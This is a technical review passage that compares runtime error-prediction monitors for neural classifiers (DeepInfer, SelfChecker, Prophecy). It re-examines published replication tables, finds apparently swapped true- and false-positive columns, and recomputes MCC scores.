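SURE+ improves the whole system, which is what Jaeger and colleagues said an evaluation should measure. It doesn't overturn their finding, because the score in the table is still the MSP. Much of the improvement may come from the better classifier. Recall here also counts the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so even a perfect monitor couldn't exceed an F1 of 87.2% with the first ResNet-18, or 89.9% with SURE+. That limit rose by 2.7 points, while the measured F1 rose by 3.3 points with near images and 4.3 with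 far ones.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better system, though. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 77.32% to 77.81% but worsened its AURC with near images from 202 to 258.

A smaller experiment gives a better idea of how well two thresholds would work in practice. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the source of foreign images, then tested them with handwritten digits instead. Together, the thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for the MSP alone and 24.9% for the unfamiliarity score alone. They would have reached 31.9% if chosen on the test images themselves, so not knowing which foreign images would appear lowered F1 by far more than the second threshold raised it.

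## Whether published results hold on other data and models

Nearly all the published tests of ConfidNet, DISSECTOR and SelfChecker use images, but many classifiers work on tabular data, such as loan applications or medical measurements. In 2024 Pinconschi and colleagues reran SelfChecker, which was built for images, and DeepInfer, which was built for tabular data, then tried each on the other's kind of data. They also included a third tool, Prophecy. They concluded that DeepInfer generally performed best, but the counts in their results tables don't add up, and when the most likely mistake is corrected, that conclusion no longer holds.

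### How DeepInfer works

Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, borrowed an idea from program verification, the weakest precondition. This is the least demanding condition on a program's input that guarantees a desired output. If a program doubles $x$ and the result must be at least 10, the weakest precondition is $x \ge 5$. DeepInfer tries to do the same for a trained network:

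1. Require the network's output to be at least 0.95.
2. Starting at the last layer, use the layer's weights and activation function to turn the condition on its output into a condition on its input. Repeat this for each earlier layer.
3. At the first layer, this leaves one condition for each input feature, such as a minimum blood glucose level for a diabetes classifier.
4. Count how often the validation examples violate each condition. The average count per feature is the threshold.
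5. For new data, compare the violations of each feature with the threshold. If most features are above it, the verdict is "incorrect", and if most are below it, "correct". A tie gives "uncertain", which counts as an alarm.

Step 2 is only approximate. A neuron's output depends on a weighted sum of its inputs, and a limit on a sum generally can't be split into separate limits on each term. Suppose the whole network is one sigmoid neuron with weights of 2 and −1 and no bias. Its output is at least 0.95 when $2x_1 - x_2 \ge 2.94$. DeepInfer inverts the weights by least squares, and the smallest solution gives the conditions $x_1 \ge 1.18$ and $x_2 \ge -0.59$. These conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for a high output. The input (2, 3) meets both but gives an output of only 0.73, while (1, −2) violates both and gives 0.98.

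Even an exact precondition would guarantee only a high output, not a correct answer. Many of the classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tested have a single output, which is close to 1 for "yes" and close to 0 for "no". A confident "no" therefore fails the 0.95 condition even when it is correct.

The published algorithm also seems incomplete. Its threshold is a count over the whole validation set, which can be in the dozens, while a new input can violate each condition only once. As written, the algorithm would trust almost any input, so the released code presumably puts the two numbers on the same scale.

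### DeepInfer's original results

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small classifiers, with three to seven layers, for four tabular datasets covering diabetes patients, house prices, bank customers and German credit applicants. For the more accurate classifiers, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.84 for DeepInfer, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker.

These F1 scores aren't comparable, because F1 in the table is computed with correct predictions as positives for DeepInfer but, in at least some rows, with errors as positives for SelfChecker. One German credit classifier made two errors on 200 applicants. SelfChecker raised no alarms, so it missed both errors and its F1 was 0. DeepInfer also missed both and raised five false alarms, but its F1 was 0.98. On the most accurate diabetes classifier, DeepInfer's F1 was 0.87, although it caught only one of 34 errors and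 raised one false alarm.

MCC, the correlation between alarms and actual errors, doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive. Calculated from DeepInfer's published counts, it averages 0.00 over the 29 classifiers, so by this measure the alarms didn't, on average, help a user identify wrong answers. The average counts MCC as zero for the seven classifiers on which DeepInfer raised no alarms.

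This test was poorly suited to SelfChecker, which crashed on five of the bank classifiers and raised no alarms on 15 of the other classifiers. Ahmed and colleagues found that it couldn't handle networks with a single output, and its developers told them it had been evaluated on image networks with more than eight layers.

Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violated conditions and wrong predictions. Their published totals give this figure if each of the 29 classifiers is one data point. But the bank data has 2,116 test cases and the diabetes data only 153, so a bank classifier has more violations and more errors because it has more cases. Among the 12 bank classifiers, which all processed the same cases, the correlation is −0.38. Neither correlation shows whether DeepInfer can identify the individual inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

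### How Prophecy works

Prophecy looks for rules in the values of a network's inner neurons. It has several uses, including explaining and repairing networks, and Pinconschi and colleagues were the first to use it for predicting errors. In that role it works as follows:

1. Run labeled examples through the classifier, record the neuron values in the chosen layers, and mark each example as right or wrong.
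2. For each layer, train a decision tree to predict the mark from the neuron values. Every path through the tree is a rule, such as "if neuron 3 is at most 1.2 and neuron 7 is above 0.4, the answer is wrong".
3. At run time, let each layer's tree judge the new input, and take the majority verdict. As with DeepInfer, a tie is "uncertain" and counts as an alarm.

Prophecy, like SelfChecker, combines votes from several layers, but its decision trees learn directly from past errors instead of inferring a class. For image networks, Prophecy uses only the dense layers near the output, so it has far fewer neurons to search.

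*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version of the tool that can also prove some rules. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, one rule with 12 conditions covered 4,332 training images of the digit 5. A separate solver took 15 seconds to prove that the network outputs "5" everywhere in the region of inputs and neuron values that these images span. For a rule about the digit 2, the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the other three. These proofs can't show that the network's output is correct, because an image inside the region may really be another digit.

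The rules for wrong answers have no such proof, and they did worse on new data. One rule for the same network covered 54 training errors, about half of the total, with no false alarms. On new images, it caught 30% of the errors, and 80% of its alarms were correct.

A test on CLIP, which matches images to text, went much worse. Gopinath and colleagues used CLIP to tell cars from trucks, and collected 97 images it got wrong and 400 it got right. They then searched for rules that predict right or wrong answers from 263,168 activations in one inner layer. They think the results show potential. The published rates imply that the test set had 49 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and that the best rule for wrong answers flagged 11 images, of which CLIP had got four (36%) wrong. Picking images at random would give 33%. CLIP was right on 67.0% of the images covered by the best rule for right answers,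 compared with 67.1% of all the test images.

Both rules had been perfectly precise on the training images. With 263,168 activations and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find a few thresholds that separate right answers from wrong ones by chance.

The newer version of Prophecy also stores the trained trees instead of searching a list of rules, which cut the time per check by about 70% on average. This change doesn't affect how the rules are learned.

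### Rerunning the tools on their own data

Pinconschi and colleagues built two programs to test all three monitors in the same way. TrustBench downloads and prepares datasets and classifiers, and divides the data into training, validation and test sets. TrustDNN then runs each monitor as a plug-in, compares its alarms with the classifier's errors, and records the monitor's running time and memory use.

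SelfChecker could be rerun on only one network, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, because SelfChecker's developers had released no other. The F1 was almost the same as in the original test, which supports the published result for that network. The results for the other nine image classifiers in the 2021 test remain unchecked.

DeepInfer's results were harder to reproduce. They matched exactly for the eight diabetes and house-price classifiers, but many didn't match for the 21 bank and credit classifiers. Pinconschi and colleagues traced some of the differences to the released scripts. One version left out a branch of the decision procedure, and others read precomputed values from files. The package also contained two copies of the classifiers, and one copy had two of the bank classifiers swapped. Yet according to *Artifact for the Paper "Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models"* (2024),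 the developers had submitted the package for a badge that marks research code as reusable.

For the bank data, the rerun by Pinconschi and colleagues is more believable than the original study by Ahmed and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.1% for one classifier but also list 1,044 errors on 2,116 cases, which would be an accuracy of 51%. Pinconschi and colleagues counted 403 errors for the same classifier, which fits the stated accuracy.

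Results that match exactly can also share a mistake. Both papers list 145 errors on 292 cases for a house-price classifier, even though its stated accuracy is 89.8%. When Pinconschi and colleagues prepared the house-price data again from the source, rescaling the features, this classifier classified 83.6% of the new test cases correctly. The original test data had therefore probably been prepared differently from the training data.

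The apparent contradiction between two tables in the DeepInfer paper by Ahmed and colleagues, over 119 predictions by a diabetes classifier, seems to come from a misreading of the label "ActTP". Pinconschi and colleagues take it to mean wrong predictions, but Ahmed and colleagues define it as right predictions, so the tables agree on this point.

The same two tables do conflict on DeepInfer's alarms. For another diabetes classifier, one table lists 79 predictions that DeepInfer judged incorrect, but the other implies that DeepInfer accepted all 153 predictions.

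### Getting each tool to run on the other's data

Neither DeepInfer nor SelfChecker worked on the other's data as released.

DeepInfer stopped with a matrix-multiplication error on CIFAR-10 because it accepts only flat lists of numbers as input, and CIFAR-10's color images are 32 × 32 × 3 arrays. It also couldn't process softmax outputs or activation functions defined as separate layers, both common in image classifiers. Pinconschi and colleagues got it to run by deriving its conditions at a smaller inner layer and skipping the layers it couldn't process, but the modified version no longer checks conditions on the input, which was the method's main idea.

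SelfChecker failed on tables while estimating densities. The estimate requires inverting a covariance matrix, which describes how the neurons in a layer vary together. If one neuron's output is always exactly twice another's, for example, the matrix might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small number to each diagonal entry. Adding 0.1 raises the determinant to 0.51, so the matrix can be inverted. Pinconschi and colleagues made a change of this kind. This change alters SelfChecker much less than the other repair alters DeepInfer, although the size of the added number affects how smooth the estimated densities are.

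Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without changes. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 29 for DeepInfer and 41 for SelfChecker. Prophecy and DeepInfer each took 2 to 3 milliseconds to check an image.

Pinconschi and colleagues then compared the three monitors on the same 30 classifiers, 29 for tables and one for images. These are the MCCs they report:

| Monitor | Average over 29 table classifiers | CIFAR-10 ConvNet |
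|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Prophecy scored very low on CIFAR-10 because, like ConfidNet, it learned from the classifier's training images, on which the classifier made few mistakes. Pinconschi and colleagues report that Prophecy's MCC rose to 0.50 when they trained it on equal numbers of the classifier's right and wrong answers.

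### Checking the printed tables

The appendix lists true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for every monitor and classifier. Pinconschi and colleagues say they count errors as positive, so the errors a monitor caught (TP) and the errors it missed (FN) must add up to the classifier's total errors, which they list in a separate table.

The CIFAR-10 ConvNet made 1,955 errors, so the errors each method caught (TP) and missed (FN) should add up to 1,955. In SelfChecker's row they do, at 1,244 and 711. In DeepInfer's row they are 3,938 and 463, which add up to 4,401, so those counts can't be right.

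The TP and FP columns for DeepInfer and Prophecy appear to be swapped. In all 61 rows for these methods, TP + TN equals the number of right answers, which should equal FP + TN. Swapping the columns back makes every row match the classifier's numbers of errors and right answers.

The number of alarms provides another check. DeepInfer raised 748 alarms on one bank classifier that made 202 errors. The printed row lists 597 true positives, 151 false positives and 51 missed errors, which would mean 648 errors in total. If the true and false positives are swapped, the caught and missed errors add up to 202 and the alarms still add up to 748. No other arrangement of the four printed numbers fits both totals.

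The swap makes a large difference on CIFAR-10:

| Monitor | Errors caught, of 1,955 | False alarms, on 8,045 right answers | Printed MCC | Corrected MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,244 | 207 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Prophecy, balanced training | 1,423 | 1,511 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| DeepInfer | 1,492 | 3,938 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 186 | 91 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Pinconschi and colleagues write that DeepInfer and SelfChecker do equally well on images. On the corrected counts, DeepInfer catches somewhat more errors than SelfChecker, but it raises 19 times as many false alarms and rejects almost half of the classifier's correct predictions.

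DeepInfer's results on tables change even more. The next table gives average MCCs, printed and corrected.

| Data | Classifiers | DeepInfer | Prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 12 | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| German credit | 9 | 0.34 → −0.15 | 0.27 → 0.18 |
| House prices | 4 | 0.53 → −0.08 | 0.32 → 0.35 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 0.34 → 0.02 | 0.23 → 0.12 |
| All | 29 | 0.41 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.21 |

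DeepInfer's corrected MCC is negative on 15 of the 29 classifiers, positive on 11 and zero on the three where it raised no alarms. On one German credit classifier, the printed row shows 33 justified alarms and three false ones, while the corrected row shows three justified and 33 false. Prophecy's corrected MCC is positive on 28 of the 29.

The corrected average for DeepInfer also fits the 0.00 calculated from its developers' counts. The printed average of 0.41 would mean DeepInfer worked far better in a replication than in the original experiments.

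The mistake most likely comes from TrustDNN's scoring code. SelfChecker reports only its final scores, and Pinconschi and colleagues couldn't get its individual alarms, so TrustDNN can't have scored it from alarms as it did DeepInfer and Prophecy. A mistake in the shared code would therefore affect those two tools but not SelfChecker, which is the pattern in the tables. The notes for the July 2024 release of the code, *trustdnn/issta2024* (trustdnn, 2024), mention a new paper title and an updated link but no correction to the results. An earlier archive, *Artifacts and Results from the TrustDNN Replication Package for ISSTA2024 submission* (2024), has the effectiveness scores in separate files, which could confirm the swap.

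### SelfChecker's results on tables

SelfChecker's rows for the table classifiers have a different problem that swapping columns doesn't fix. All 12 bank rows imply 538 errors, but only two of the bank classifiers made that many, and the other ten made between 189 and 212. Similarly, all four house-price rows imply 72 errors and all four diabetes rows imply 32, regardless of which classifier SelfChecker monitored. One house-price row reports that SelfChecker caught 62 errors by a classifier that made only 18. In total, 16 of the 29 rows contradict the listed errors.

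Single-output classifiers would explain this. Image classifiers have one output per class, so a program can identify the predicted class by finding the largest output. If a network has only one output, that output is always the largest, and the program would record the same predicted class for every input. The number of "errors" would then equal the number of test cases in the other class, which is the same for every classifier tested on the same data.

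If this is right, the 16 rows measure how well SelfChecker tells the two classes apart, which is the classifier's own task, rather than how well it predicts the classifier's errors. In one such row, SelfChecker's decisions were "correct" on 86% of the house-price cases, and the classifier's own accuracy on them was 88%.

The real MCCs can't be recovered from the printed counts, but the counts can be used to calculate an upper limit. SelfChecker raised 72 alarms on the house-price classifier, which made only 18 errors. At least 54 of the alarms were therefore false, which limits the MCC to 0.38, yet the printed value is 0.73. Using the upper limit for all 16 rows that don't add up, and the printed values for the 13 that do, gives a highest possible average of 0.25 instead of the reported 0.33. SelfChecker would reach 0.25 only if it caught every error in all 16 cases.

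On the ten bank classifiers with inconsistent rows, SelfChecker would have been useless in practice. It accepted between 65 and 155 of the 1,058 test cases, although each classifier got about 850 right, so it must have rejected at least 82% of the right answers.

### Which monitor did best

After the swap, DeepInfer has the lowest average on tabular data, and on CIFAR-10 it is far behind both SelfChecker and the balanced version of Prophecy. The printed results therefore don't support the verdict that DeepInfer does best.

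Choosing between Prophecy and SelfChecker is harder on tabular data. On the 13 classifiers whose rows add up for all three monitors, Prophecy averages 0.25, SelfChecker 0.24 and DeepInfer −0.11. Across all 29 classifiers, Prophecy averages 0.21, and SelfChecker could beat that only if its alarms matched the errors almost perfectly in the 16 unclear cases. SelfChecker is clearly best on CIFAR-10.

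For their comparison on CIFAR-10, Pinconschi and colleagues restricted SelfChecker to dense layers with activation functions, and it caught 1,244 errors with 207 false alarms. With all the activation layers, it had caught 1,251 with 239 false alarms. At least on this network, searching a few late layers seems to work as well as the full search, which is also encouraging for developers worried about how much computation the search takes.

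Even the corrected results on tabular data are weak evidence about monitors in general. All nine German credit classifiers got exactly 67 of 100 applicants right, and in the original DeepInfer tests all nine got exactly 198 of 200 right. Networks of very different sizes are very unlikely to make the same number of errors each time unless they give every applicant the same answer. If a classifier does that, predicting its errors is the same as predicting the applicants' true class, so the test measures whether a monitor can classify applicants rather than whether it can recognize an unreliable answer.

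The 13 rows that add up for SelfChecker probably all involve classifiers that always give the same answer. Their accuracies are between 49% and 67%, and a program that assumes constant answers would count the errors correctly only for such a classifier. A developer who found one should retrain it instead of adding a monitor.

The test sets are also small, with 100 credit applicants and 77 diabetes patients. With 100 cases, random alarms can easily give an MCC of 0.1 or −0.1. Testing nine classifiers on the same 100 applicants doesn't remove much of this uncertainty.

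Some of the test cases probably weren't new to the classifiers. The classifiers came already trained, and Pinconschi and colleagues say they don't know how much the training data overlapped with the data they used. The original DeepInfer package kept about 20% of each table for testing. If the developers trained the classifiers on the rest, and the new split was independent of the old one, about four in five of the new test cases would have been in the training data. The classifiers would then make fewer errors, and perhaps different errors, than on new cases.

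The comparison also omits the simplest baseline, the MSP. For a classifier with one output $p$, the MSP is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so an output of 0.55 would suggest a likely error and an output of 0.99 would not. Pinconschi and colleagues excluded softmax scores because earlier papers had described them as unreliable. Computing the MSP would have taken almost no extra work, and without it nobody can tell whether Prophecy's average of 0.21 is better than the MSP would have achieved.

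Two members of the same group have since tried another kind of monitor. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) map an image classifier's internal features to those of CLIP, which can be compared with words. For each image, the monitor checks 324 pairs of concepts, such as whether the features are closer to "wheels" than to "ears". It raises an alarm if the resulting pattern is more like those of past errors than those of past correct answers. They report about 80% accuracy in detecting errors, but they tested only one ResNet-18 classifier on one ten-class image dataset. How good that accuracy is depends on how many errors the test set contained.
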